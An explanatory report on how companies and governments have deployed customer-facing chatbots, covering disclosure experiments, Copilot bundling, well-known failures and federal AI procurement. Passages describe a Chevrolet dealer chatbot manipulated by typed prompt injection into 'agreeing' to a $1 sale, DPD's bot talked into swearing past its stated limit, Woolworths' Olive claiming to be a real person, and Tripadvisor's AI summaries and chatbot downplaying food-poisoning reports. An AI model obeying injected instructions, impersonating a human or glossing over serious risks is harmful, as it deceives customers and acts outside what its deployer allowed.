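The university's announcement does not give the size of the drop, so it could be large or barely noticeable in a shop. It is also unclear what the other group saw. Rogelberg (2024), in *'Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?'*, describes a choice between the labels "AI-powered" and "high tech", and mentions about 200 participants, which may refer to one experiment in the series. If the other group saw "high tech" instead of no such phrase, the experiment shows less about AI, because it shows only that one advertising phrase sells better than another.

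The rest of the description stayed the same, so the experiment measures the effect of the words. It can't show how buyers would react to a television that used AI to do something they valued. Gursoy's explanation is that companies have not told people what the AI in a coffee maker or refrigerator is for.

A more recent experiment suggests that distrust of AI products depends on what buyers know about them. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better ratings raised people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and how much they thought it was worth. Participants treated products with no label much like those with a middling one. All the products used AI, so the experiment does not contradict Cicek's, but it suggests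 that people who know nothing else about an AI product assume it is average rather than bad.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, measured purchases rather than stated intentions. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, these were customers of a financial services company, and the researchers varied when, if ever, customers learned that the caller was a chatbot. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When customers heard at the start that they were talking to a chatbot, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

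For every 100 sales by the undisclosed chatbot, the disclosed one made about 20 and an inexperienced worker about 25. With the same script and voice, the program went from matching the company's good salespeople to doing slightly worse than its beginners. Customers were curter with the disclosed bot and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues treat this as prejudice against a competent machine, but customers who did not ask for a sales call may just feel freer to hang up when there is no person to offend. A lost sale is also a loss to the company, but not necessarily to the customer.

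Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, and randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from its chatbot dispatcher. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut the drivers' response rate by about 11%.

| Experiment | People | What they learned | Outcome | Effect |
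|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Over 6,200 customers | The seller is a chatbot | Purchases | Down more than 79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 11,000 truck drivers | The dispatcher is a chatbot | Responses to the call | Down about 11% |

The table does not show that aversion to chatbots has faded, because the outcomes differ and responding to a dispatcher takes less commitment than buying a financial product. One plausible reason for the gap is that a dispatcher's call may bring the driver paid work, and people may mind a machine less when they want what it offers.

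Neither result applies directly to a chat window on a website, where hardly anyone mistakes the chatbot for a person. In an experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared about 500 people who saw an AI label with about 500 who saw none. In the first group, 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, as did 98% of the second. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A company that adds a text chatbot today should therefore expect its customers to know from the start that it is an AI, and to bring whatever distrust or goodwill they already have.

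### Copilot in a product people already had

Someone buying a smart television can choose another model, but Microsoft 365 subscribers already depended on Word and Excel when Microsoft added Copilot. The ACCC's lawsuit over that change is largely about how hard it was to decline. Microsoft did not mention the cheaper "Classic" plan, which came without Copilot, in two e-mails and a blog post about the change. To find it, a subscriber had to open the account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

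A customer who disliked Copilot but needed Word would have had to start cancelling their subscription to learn about the Classic plan. The regulator believes that many subscribers would have chosen that plan if they had known about it. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that the regulator told the court that, because Microsoft concealed the plan, fewer people opted out of AI and the higher price. Microsoft later e-mailed customers to say that they could stay on their current plan or move to the Classic one and receive a refund.

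Microsoft has since filed a defence, which the law firm Maddocks summarises in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). Microsoft accepts that the messages did not mention the Classic plan, but argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing. It describes the Classic plan as a downgrade because it was a temporary offer to keep people who were about to leave, and would get no further AI updates. It also points to a support article and a blog post from January 2025 that did mention the plan. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle to win with these arguments, because a customer who reads a message setting out their choices would expect it to include the cheaper plan.

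No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the same practice in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026). The UK's followed in July, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). But Gelling's *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* (2025) reports that New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint from Consumer NZ.

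From January 2025, Microsoft let subscribers turn Copilot off with a "disable Copilot" setting. This didn't restore the old price, but switching to the Classic plan did. A subscriber who disabled Copilot and kept paying for it still appears in the sales figures as a customer who bought it.

The case is about whether Microsoft sold its subscriptions honestly, so a ruling against the company would not show that subscribers disliked Copilot. Some use it and would have paid extra for it. But the number of people who stayed on the more expensive plan is weak evidence of demand, because many did not know they had a choice. The share who took the refund would be better evidence, though people who ignored the e-mail kept Copilot automatically.

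### Why default settings inflate usage figures

Many people leave settings as they find them because they don't care, don't have time or don't know the setting exists. The same feature can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on whether it is on by default.

Suppose a program has 1,000,000 subscribers. Of these, 100,000 want a new AI assistant, 200,000 would rather not have it and 700,000 don't care. Changing the setting takes some effort, so only half of the people with a preference do it.

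| Subscribers with the assistant switched on (invented) | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Want it | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Don't care | 700,000 | 0 |
| Would rather not have it | 100,000 | 0 |
| Total | 900,000 | 50,000 |

The maker can report 900,000 users with the assistant on by default or 50,000 with it off, without changing the product or anyone's opinion of it. Both figures are misleading, because 100,000 people want the assistant. The off-by-default figure misses half of them, including some who never learned that the feature existed. A maker can therefore have an honest reason to switch a useful feature on for everyone.

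Counting only people who open the assistant can still overstate demand. If its button sits where another button used to be, and 30% of the indifferent subscribers press it by mistake once a month, they add 210,000 "monthly users", more than twice the number who want it. Repeat use and sales at a separate price are more informative. The maker could also switch the assistant off for a random sample of subscribers, tell them how to restore it, and count how many do.

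Defaults affect safety as well as statistics, because a system that reaches more people can harm more people. In the example, 800,000 of the 900,000 people with the assistant switched on did not want it or did not care. Most of them face less risk than its regular users, because the assistant can't give them wrong answers if they never open it. But if its summaries appear unasked above a document or an e-mail, even people who never chose it may read and act on its mistakes. Asking each subscriber once, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to select, would keep most of the benefit and remove much of that exposure.

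Company chatbots are also a default, since many support pages open with a chat window. That should increase their use, so it is more surprising that use has not grown since 2022. To use ChatGPT instead, a customer has to leave the support page and open it.

### Wants that people discover by using a product

Companies don't necessarily have to wait for customers to ask for a chatbot. A company that surveyed people about AI in 2021 would have learned very little about how they would use ChatGPT. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them by choice. In the Qualtrics research, 73% of consumers said they used AI for daily tasks, and comfort with it had rebounded after a low the year before. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the chatbot reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before, so some resistance may fade as people gain experience.

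People may also enjoy a conversation more than they expected to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each selected a book under one of five set-ups. Average ratings of the overall experience ranged from 4.03 to 4.16 in the four chat versions, against 3.85 in the one without chat. Satisfaction followed a similar pattern, but most of those differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A more pleasant visit may be reason enough for a bookshop to offer chat, but it matters less at a tax office, where people mainly need the right answer.

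The popularity of ChatGPT is good evidence that people want a general assistant, but it may be evidence against demand for a particular company's chatbot. A retailer's chatbot could offer something new when few people had an AI tool, but now it has to offer more than the assistant already on the customer's phone. Its advantage is mostly its access to the customer's orders and account.

Voluntary use is also a limited measure of need because people often can't tell whether a chatbot's answers are correct. They can tell whether the chatbot is quick and polite, but they asked because they didn't know the answer. Suppose someone asks whether she qualifies for a housing grant, and the chatbot wrongly tells her she doesn't. She gives it five stars and never applies. She may well use it again, and both her rating and her repeat use will count in the chatbot's favour. Somebody would have to check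 the answer against the grant's rules to discover the mistake.

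## What happened when shops, restaurants and travel companies deployed chatbots?

The chatbot failures that became famous are mostly obvious ones, because people may never find out about subtler errors, such as a wrong answer about a housing grant. A shopper notices at once when a supermarket's phone assistant starts talking about its mother. The famous failures differ a good deal in how much people lost and in whether a simpler tool would have done the job.

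### The supermarket assistant that talked about its mother

Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, has used an assistant called Olive since 2018. Olive tracks orders and finds products at any hour, online and by phone. An order-status page and a product search can do the same for customers online, and a recorded menu could read out an order's status to callers.

In February 2026, customers complained that Olive, Woolworths' AI assistant, had become oddly personal. When one gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year, according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Another heard fake typing sounds while Olive looked something up. A user on X said that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person" on a call with the user's mother. The Robin Report's *Woolworths' Chatbot Went Rogue* reports that Olive also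 mentioned an uncle who "was one of the first ever fuel cells".

Woolworths said that a member of staff had written the birthday lines several years earlier to make Olive more personable, although they had looked like a language model inventing a family for itself. Uri Gal, a professor of information systems, thinks a date of birth probably triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a script of if-then branches. Gal's article, University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), bases this on the company's comments to the press. Woolworths had announced a deal with Google the month before, so it had a reason to blame an old script rather than its AI, but the details support its account. Different callers heard much the same remark at the same point in the call, whereas a language model would probably have varied it, and the line about the fuel-cell uncle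 reads like a joke somebody wrote.

So staff almost certainly wrote the lines about the mother. The Robin Report also blames the language model, but offers no evidence that the model generated any of the remarks. Woolworths' explanation covers only the birthday responses, not the chatbot's claim to be a real person.

The failure that made Olive famous therefore came from its rule-based part, and anyone who read the script could have found the lines before a customer did. The lines may have been less annoying when they were new. Wilson writes in the newsletter The Sizzle that Olive began as a chatbot on the company's website, where customers can skip a weak joke in a second instead of waiting for it to finish, as they must on the phone.

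The calls wasted some of people's time and annoyed them, and Woolworths removed the script. Gal also says further testing found wrong prices for basic items, which could cost shoppers money. When asked the price of one product, Olive instead checked whether it was in stock and explained pickup fees. Gal says a language model has no access to today's prices without a working connection to a live database. Nobody has reported what any shopper lost because of wrong prices. Woolworths has been more careful with the next version, built with Google, which it released first to its roughly 200,000 staff, according to iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff*.

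### A missing parcel and a poem

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a missing parcel that the delivery company DPD was meant to bring him. A tracking page is enough for most parcels, but often not for a missing one. The simplest adequate tool here was a phone number or a form that reached someone who could look for it.

Beauchamp told Sky News that DPD's chatbot could not give him information about the parcel, pass him to a person or supply the call centre's number, JOE (2024) reports. He then tried to find out what it could do, in an exchange that went viral. It told him a joke and wrote a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD. When he asked it to swear, it first replied that it was not allowed to, but then did.

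DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, according to *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The company disabled the AI part at once, and the chatbot seemed to be back online within days. DPD also said it had used AI in its chat for years.

Beauchamp had asked the chatbot to swear, so the swearing harmed only DPD's reputation. His problem was the missing parcel, and after ten minutes he was "no closer" to finding it. DPD explained the swearing but not why a customer with a missing parcel couldn't reach a person. If Beauchamp had closed the window, the conversation would have counted as a success in a log that measured containment (whether a chat ends without a transfer to staff).

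### A car for one dollar

A car dealer's website usually lists cars with prices and has a form for contacting the sales team. In 2023 the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer in California, also had a chatbot that used ChatGPT to answer customers' questions. The software company Fullpath supplied it and had sold similar chatbots to hundreds of other dealers.

Chris Bakke, a software developer, told the chatbot to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot agreed. The Tahoe's list price started at $58,195, VentureBeat reports. Typing instructions straight into the chat, as Bakke did, is about the simplest form of prompt injection. Another visitor had the chatbot write computer code, according to the motoring site MotorBiscuit.

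Bakke did not get the car. Futurism reports that Fullpath shut down the chatbot on the Watsonville site. Other dealers began to disable their chatbots too. The Autopian tried some dealers' chatbots about a day after the flaw became public, and they refused requests that weren't about cars.

The promise was harmless largely because the chatbot could only generate text. It had no access to an invoice, a contract or a payment system, so a person would have had to approve the sale. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a similar story from February 2026, in which a customer talked a small British company's chatbot into an 80% discount. That story rests on a single unverified Reddit post.

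### Taking orders at the drive-through

Restaurants can't replace drive-through ordering with a tracking link, because somebody has to hear "a large one, no ice, actually make that two" and enter it correctly. Currently an employee with a headset does this, who is flexible but expensive and often busy with something else. Regular customers can avoid the conversation by ordering in an app, but a driver who pulls in without ordering ahead has to speak.

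McDonald's began testing an automated order-taker from IBM in 2021, eventually at more than 100 drive-throughs. The system made mistakes taking orders, so some customers got the wrong food or had to repeat themselves, and customers shared videos of the errors. Neither company published how often they happened. Morris (2024) reported in *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* that McDonald's ended the partnership in June 2024 and planned to remove the systems by the end of July. The test began before ChatGPT existed, so its failure is weak evidence about current language models.

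McDonald's tried again with Google. In June 2026 it was testing ArchIQ, which takes spoken orders in English and Spanish, at five American restaurants. According to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026), a franchise owner wrote that 90% of orders had been "completed without human escalations". Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) reports that by October the company was citing an accuracy rate above 90%, and that it expects a broader American launch in 2027.

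The two figures measure different things. The franchise owner's 90% is close to a containment rate, the share of orders completed without an employee's help, and some of those orders can still be wrong. It also implies that about one order in ten needs an employee, so the restaurant has to keep someone within reach of the headset. The accuracy figure would be more useful if McDonald's had published how it defines an accurate order and how accurate its employees are by the same measure.

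In 2025, the research firm Intouch Insight compared drive-throughs that used AI with the wider industry. Those with AI got 83% of orders right, against an industry benchmark of 87%, and were about 21 seconds faster. If both differences came from the AI, then for every 25 cars there would be one extra wrong order and a total saving of about nine minutes (25 × 21 seconds = 525 seconds). That might suit a restaurant with a long queue, but it is worse for the customer who gets home with the wrong order. The restaurants that adopted AI may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how busy they are.

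Tech Times UK cautions that Archy's 90% is not comparable with either of Intouch's figures, because the systems and methods differ. McDonald's also says customers are more satisfied at the test restaurants than nationally, but the five restaurants were hand-picked for the trial and may already have been better than average.

Besides a new voice, McDonald's ArchIQ system has scales that detect a missing item before the food reaches the customer. They should catch an employee who forgets the fries, but they won't catch an order the system misheard, because the bag will weigh the right amount for the wrong order. The company is also preparing to expand before the trial has ended. In June 2026, according to PYMNTS, only five restaurants were testing the system, but every American restaurant was getting the Google hardware for a wider launch. If the trial goes badly, the money already spent will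 make it harder for McDonald's to stop.

Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, announced an expansion of AI ordering with the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2025, partly to improve accuracy and shorten queues. With four or five cars waiting, the system could suggest items that the kitchen can prepare quickly, according to Axios' *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (2025). Later that year a prankster crashed the system at a Taco Bell by ordering 18,000 cups of water, The Robin Report says. An employee would have dismissed the order. Ordinary software that rejects any order above, say, 50 of one item would also have stopped it, even if the language model didn't recognise the joke. The episode hasn't deterred the industry, and in June 2026 ABC News still named Taco Bell and Wendy's among the chains that had introduced AI ordering.

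### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline reduces after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

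This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website with the correct rule, that the airline did not accept requests after the trip. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply.

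After weeks of e-mails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The employee also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused to pay. It offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada made three main arguments.

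- It could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.
- Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website.
- The terms of its tariff, the airline's contract with passengers, protected it.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada, in its first argument, was "in effect" suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called this "a remarkable submission". The wording is his, though later accounts, including Gal's, often say Air Canada argued it. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. Air Canada's argument based on its tariff failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms.

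The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The wrong answer had caused the loss because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price.

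In February 2024 Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. They seem to be C$10 too low, because Moffatt had correctly added up the two tickets to C$1,640.36 and Rivers changed the total to C$1,630.36.

Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model, although writers on AI often cite the case as an example of one making up a policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could well have been a scripted bot with an out-of-date or careless sentence in it. If so, the company failed to check its own text, which can happen with any page, form or leaflet. The ruling doesn't depend on the technology,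 and later rules on liability build on broader arguments than this one small claim.

The bereavement page was the simplest adequate tool. It already existed, was correct and was one click away. A search box that showed customers only that page would have given Moffatt the right rule.

### Expedia's travel companion

In May 2024, Expedia introduced Romie, an assistant for planning holidays with friends, which is a harder task than looking up a fare rule. Rathi Murthy, the company's chief technology officer at the time, had tried to organise a reunion trip through a "tangled web" of e-mails and messages. Romie was meant to summarise a group chat and use the result in Expedia's search, watch for disruptions such as bad weather, and suggest places to eat near the hotel, according to Travel Weekly's *Expedia Group unveils Romie, an AI assistant*. Expedia's ordinary search and filters already let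 customers find and book a room, but didn't help a group of friends agree on a city.

Expedia's chatbot, Romie, gave answers that were too general to be useful. Shilpa Ranganathan, the company's chief product officer, said that customers gave up when the replies didn't draw on Expedia's own data about rooms, rates and reservations. A related planner in the Hotels.com app, which ran on the same technology, had similar trouble when the travel publication Skift tested it in 2025. *Hotels.com chatbot trip planner*, by the consultancy Horwath HTL, recounts that the planner never built an itinerary and answered a search for Brooklyn with a hotel in Manhattan. An ordinary search with a location filter rarely makes that mistake.

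Expedia lost customers' attention and probably some bookings, but nobody has reported that a traveller lost money through Romie. The trade publication PhocusWire describes Romie as "now-defunct" and reports that Ranganathan's team has since spent a year building the systems Romie's successors need, including better tests of model output.

Expedia has also changed its view of what a chatbot should do. In May 2026 its chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said customers do not currently want one chatbot to handle a whole trip (Geraghty, 2026, *Expedia CEO warns that end-to-end AI chatbots don't work*). The company now builds smaller assistants for steps such as comparing hotels, choosing a room and getting support. People often want to plan a trip together, and some enjoy it, so a chatbot that does everything takes away a part they want to keep. Expedia still hopes to offer a complete assistant eventually.

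Expedia learned from its early launch by watching what customers did, so it did not have to wait for a lawsuit or a viral video.

### Cheerful summaries of worrying reviews

Popular hotels on Tripadvisor have thousands of reviews, more than anyone reads. Travellers have always been able to scroll through them, and can go straight to the one-star reviews. Tripadvisor now also puts an AI-written summary at the top of a hotel's page and offers a trip-planning chatbot called Ollie. The summaries use the same kind of language model as the chatbot, though travellers can't converse with them.

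In July 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? reported that Tripadvisor's summaries of guest reviews played down serious complaints. Its main example was the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a resort in Cape Verde whose cleanliness the summary described as "spotless". When Which? checked in March, the reviews underneath mentioned food poisoning 102 times. Between December 2025 and April 2026 guests posted 32 reviews with one or two stars, and in 14 of them guests said at least one person had fallen seriously ill. At least 412 holidaymakers who say they became ill after staying at the hotel have joined a legal action against it. RIU, the hotel's operator, says its hotels in Cape Verde follow the strictest international hygiene standards.

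When Which? asked the chatbot Ollie about the risk of food poisoning at the resort, it replied that this was "quite unlikely" and that the resort had a strong reputation for hygiene. Several guests at a hotel in Turkey had complained of sexual harassment by staff, but the summary described the service as "friendly" and mentioned lapses "noted by a few".

The summaries focus on what reviewers mention most often. Tripadvisor told Which? that "serious but relatively rare" problems may therefore not appear as a main theme, Pasola reports in the organisation's travel magazine. Suppose a hotel gets 1,000 reviews a year, of which 400 praise the pool and 30 describe a guest in hospital. A summary of common themes will lead with the pool. Most travellers would rather know about the 30, even though 3% of reviews doesn't mean a 3% chance of illness, since people who fall ill are probably more likely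 to write a review. A useful summary has to weigh how bad a problem is as well as how common it is.

Google's AI overview of the same resort did better, mentioning outbreaks of illness and birds in the buffet areas. So a language model can summarise reviews without omitting the danger, and the fault lies in how Tripadvisor built its version. But a search of the reviews for "food poisoning" would have been enough to answer the question put to Ollie.

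Tripadvisor says it "fundamentally" disagrees with the investigation. It points out that users can open the quotes behind each summary and read every review, and that its systems remove summaries from hotels whose reviews warn of death, drugging or sexual assault. It agreed to look into cases where Ollie had drawn on reviews of the wrong property, but announced no change to how the summaries rank complaints.

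The number of people harmed is unknown. Which? showed that the summaries were misleading, but did not identify anyone who chose a hotel because of one and then fell ill. Some of the deaths and illnesses in the legal action date back to 2023, and Pasola says conditions at the resort are not Tripadvisor's fault. The summaries could still do a lot of harm, because every visitor to the page sees the summary first, and a single bad choice of hotel can put someone in hospital.

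### Why hotel chatbots make people uneasy

Most of these stories concern a handful of customers, but Babak Taheri and colleagues surveyed 340 adults in the United Kingdom who had used chatbots to book hotels, and asked what made them uncomfortable. Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers* describes the study. It uses a standard model from consumer psychology in which something about the chatbot (the stimulus) affects how a person feels, and that feeling affects what the person does.

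Customers reacted badly to chatbots that seemed inaccurate, deceptive or intrusive. Inaccuracy mattered most by far. Its path coefficient, which measures how strongly two variables in a statistical model are linked, was more than four times that for a lack of credibility. Customers who felt uneasy were less willing to continue the chat and more likely to put off or abandon their booking.

The announcement puts these effects at a drop of nearly 38% in willingness to continue and nearly double the likelihood of delaying or abandoning a booking. These figures come from survey answers, so they don't measure how many bookings hotels lost. Uneasy customers may also remember a chatbot as less accurate than it was. The survey can't show whether an ordinary booking form would have left customers happier, because everyone in the sample had used a chatbot.

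The researchers also looked at chatbots that identify themselves as AI at the start. Disclosure eased people's discomfort with wrong answers, perhaps because they blamed the limits of the technology rather than suspecting a trick. But it increased their discomfort with chatbots they did not find credible. A hotel that discloses its chatbot may therefore find guests more forgiving of ordinary mistakes, but it still needs a credible chatbot. Olive's typing sounds take the opposite approach by imitating a person, and at least one caller hated them.

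### Which of these chatbots were unnecessary?

The table sorts the cases by whether a simpler tool would have been enough and by how much harm the chatbot did.

| Case | Would a simpler tool have been enough? | What went wrong | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolworths, Olive's family | Mostly, for order status | Old script | Wasted time |
| DPD | For routine tracking, but not for a missing parcel | No route to a person; few limits on replies | Wasted time, no help with the parcel |
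| Chevrolet dealer | Largely, a price list and contact form | The model obeyed a customer's instructions | Embarrassment |
| McDonald's with IBM | No, somebody has to take the order | Misheard orders | Wrong food, amount unknown |
| Taco Bell | No, for the same reason | No limit on quantities | A crash, embarrassment |
| Air Canada | Yes, a correct page existed | A false rule | C$650.88 |
| Expedia's Romie | For booking, but not for group planning | Answers without live data | Lost customers |
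| Tripadvisor | For specific questions, but not for an overview | Common themes crowded out serious ones | Unknown, possibly severe |

The Air Canada case is the only one in which a simpler tool would clearly have been enough and a customer demonstrably lost money, and its chatbot may not have used a language model at all. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than their reputation suggests that companies harm people by adding AI where nobody needs it. They are stronger evidence that the chatbots were poorly built, because in several cases the need was real and the product failed to meet it.

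It is debatable whether some of these chatbots were needed. Someone who thinks the drive-through employee was doing fine would call Archy unnecessary, and Intouch's accuracy figures make that view reasonable. A car dealer might defend its chatbot by saying that people browsing at midnight have questions a price list doesn't answer. DPD is the hardest case to classify. Its customers needed help from a person, so a better chatbot would have helped mainly by transferring them to one.

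The publicity a case got has little to do with the harm. The one-dollar Tahoe and the swearing bot are probably the best-known failures in the table, and in both cases customers were trying to provoke the chatbot. The Tripadvisor summaries could do much more damage, but each one looks sensible to anyone who hasn't read the reviews.

### Why failures in the news cannot give a failure rate

Journalists are much more likely to report on a chatbot that swears than on one that correctly gives 40,000 people the opening hours. Because of this selection bias, the examples that reach the public differ systematically from those that don't, so counting them gives the wrong failure rate.

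Suppose one company's chatbot gives an absurd reply once in 100,000 conversations, and another's does so once in 1,000. If the first company has 10 million conversations a year and the second has 100,000, each chatbot gives 100 absurd replies a year. The press may find the same number of screenshots from both, although the second chatbot is a hundred times less reliable. Aharon Horwitz, Fullpath's chief executive, made a similar point about the Chevrolet episode, saying that most people who tried to trick the chatbot had failed. He was defending his own product, but the public saw only the attempts that worked.

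News reports also miss failures that harm people without attracting attention. Moffatt's case is public because Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and pursued a claim over a few hundred dollars for fifteen months after the flight. Most people would have given up, and some would have concluded that they had misunderstood the rule. News reports may therefore exaggerate how often chatbots behave ridiculously and understate how often they cause losses like Moffatt's C$650.

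The three articles mostly retell the same few chatbot failures, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. Gal's article and The Robin Report both discuss Olive, then Air Canada and DPD, and Hinojosa's legal argument also relies on Air Canada.

Incidents can also be exaggerated in the retelling. The OECD's *Tripadvisor AI Summaries Mislead Travelers, Downplay Serious Hotel Complaints*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the misinformation "has led to actual harm" to travellers, but Which? never established this. Anyone counting harmful incidents in the database would include this one.

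Success stories have the opposite bias, because vendors choose them. Wilson points out that Genesys, which sells customer-service software, had published a "customer story" about Olive's voice system as proof that a company can introduce conversational AI "without sacrificing the customer experience".

A company that wants to know how often its chatbot fails has to check ordinary conversations. An airline could pick 500 at random and have staff check every answer against the fare rules. If 2% of conversations contained a false statement, the staff would find about ten such conversations. They could then enter the same questions into the website's search page and see how many it answered and how many it got wrong.

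## Why do governments buy chatbots, and how have they worked?

A public body with a bad chatbot loses few users to competitors, because someone who wants to open a restaurant in New York can't get the permits from another city. The consequences of failure come mainly through newspapers, auditors and elections. Expedia, by contrast, noticed when customers gave up on its assistant because of its vague answers. Public bodies may copy each other much as companies do, but they also face pressures of their own. Central government orders them to adopt AI, vendors offer it for almost nothing, and politicians want something new to announce.

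### Orders to adopt AI

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on AI use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It gave each major agency 180 days to write a public strategy for removing barriers to AI, and required every agency to have a Chief AI Officer, whose duties include promoting AI adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates" and says agencies will track their progress by assessing how mature their AI adoption is.

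An official with that job would find it awkward to recommend a better form instead. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an agency that fixes a confusing form can't list the work in its yearly inventory of AI uses. Similarly, rewriting help pages doesn't bring a company closer to its AI target. But OMB set no quota, and the same officers must also manage the risks of AI. An agency that wants to avoid paperwork has a reason to prefer the form, because OMB's extra rules for risky AI don't apply to it.

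Much of this structure existed before the memoranda. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that President Biden created the role of Chief AI Officer, which at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024. The Trump administration kept the officers, the agency boards and the inventories, and shifted the emphasis towards adoption.

OMB asks agencies to compare AI with their existing processes only when the AI is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Before deploying such a system, an agency has to test it and record its costs, its expected benefit over existing processes, and the concerns of an independent reviewer. An agency that did this honestly would have most of the numbers it needs to judge a chatbot. The comparison could still make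 the chatbot look better than it is if the existing process is a neglected search page.

A public chatbot that only answers questions may not count as high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses covers AI on which an agency bases its own decisions, but someone who asks a chatbot about a permit decides for themselves what to do. An agency that reads the definition this way has no duty under this rule to find out what the chatbot adds.

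OMB's purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets stricter requirements than the talk of removing barriers suggests. Agencies must test the systems on offer, as far as practicable, before choosing one. Their contracts must let them keep checking the system, with test data the vendor should not be able to see. OMB also recommends that agencies periodically review whether the system is worth its cost and risk, and set criteria for retiring it.

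However, the process begins once an agency has decided to buy AI. OMB tells agencies to look for state-of-the-art AI during market research, and no step before the contract requires them to ask whether an ordinary search page would do. The closest check is in the periodic reviews, which should cover "comparative system effectiveness", but by then the agency has already bought the system. The rules also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. A supplier may therefore add AI to software an agency already has without triggering any of these checks.

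### A chatbot for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, negotiates shared discounts through a programme called OneGov. GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to the deal in August 2025. The same month, Google offered its Gemini tools for $0.47 per agency, and GSA (2025) said the deal would speed up the adoption of AI across government. In September, xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42, which GSA (2025) advertised as the lowest price to date. Anthropic's Claude cost $1. FedScoop wrote in August 2026 that the barrier to entry had, "by design", almost disappeared. These chatbots serve civil servants rather than the public.

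An agency doesn't need much of a business case to buy a tool that costs a dollar. Suppose an assistant saves each of an agency's 10,000 employees work worth $120 a year, compared with the software they already have. At $1 for the whole agency, the gain is about $1.2 million a year. If the vendor later starts charging for use and the bill comes to $180 per employee a year, the assistant costs $600,000 a year more than it is worth, and the agency should stop using it. The agency would know this only if it had measured how much the assistant saves.

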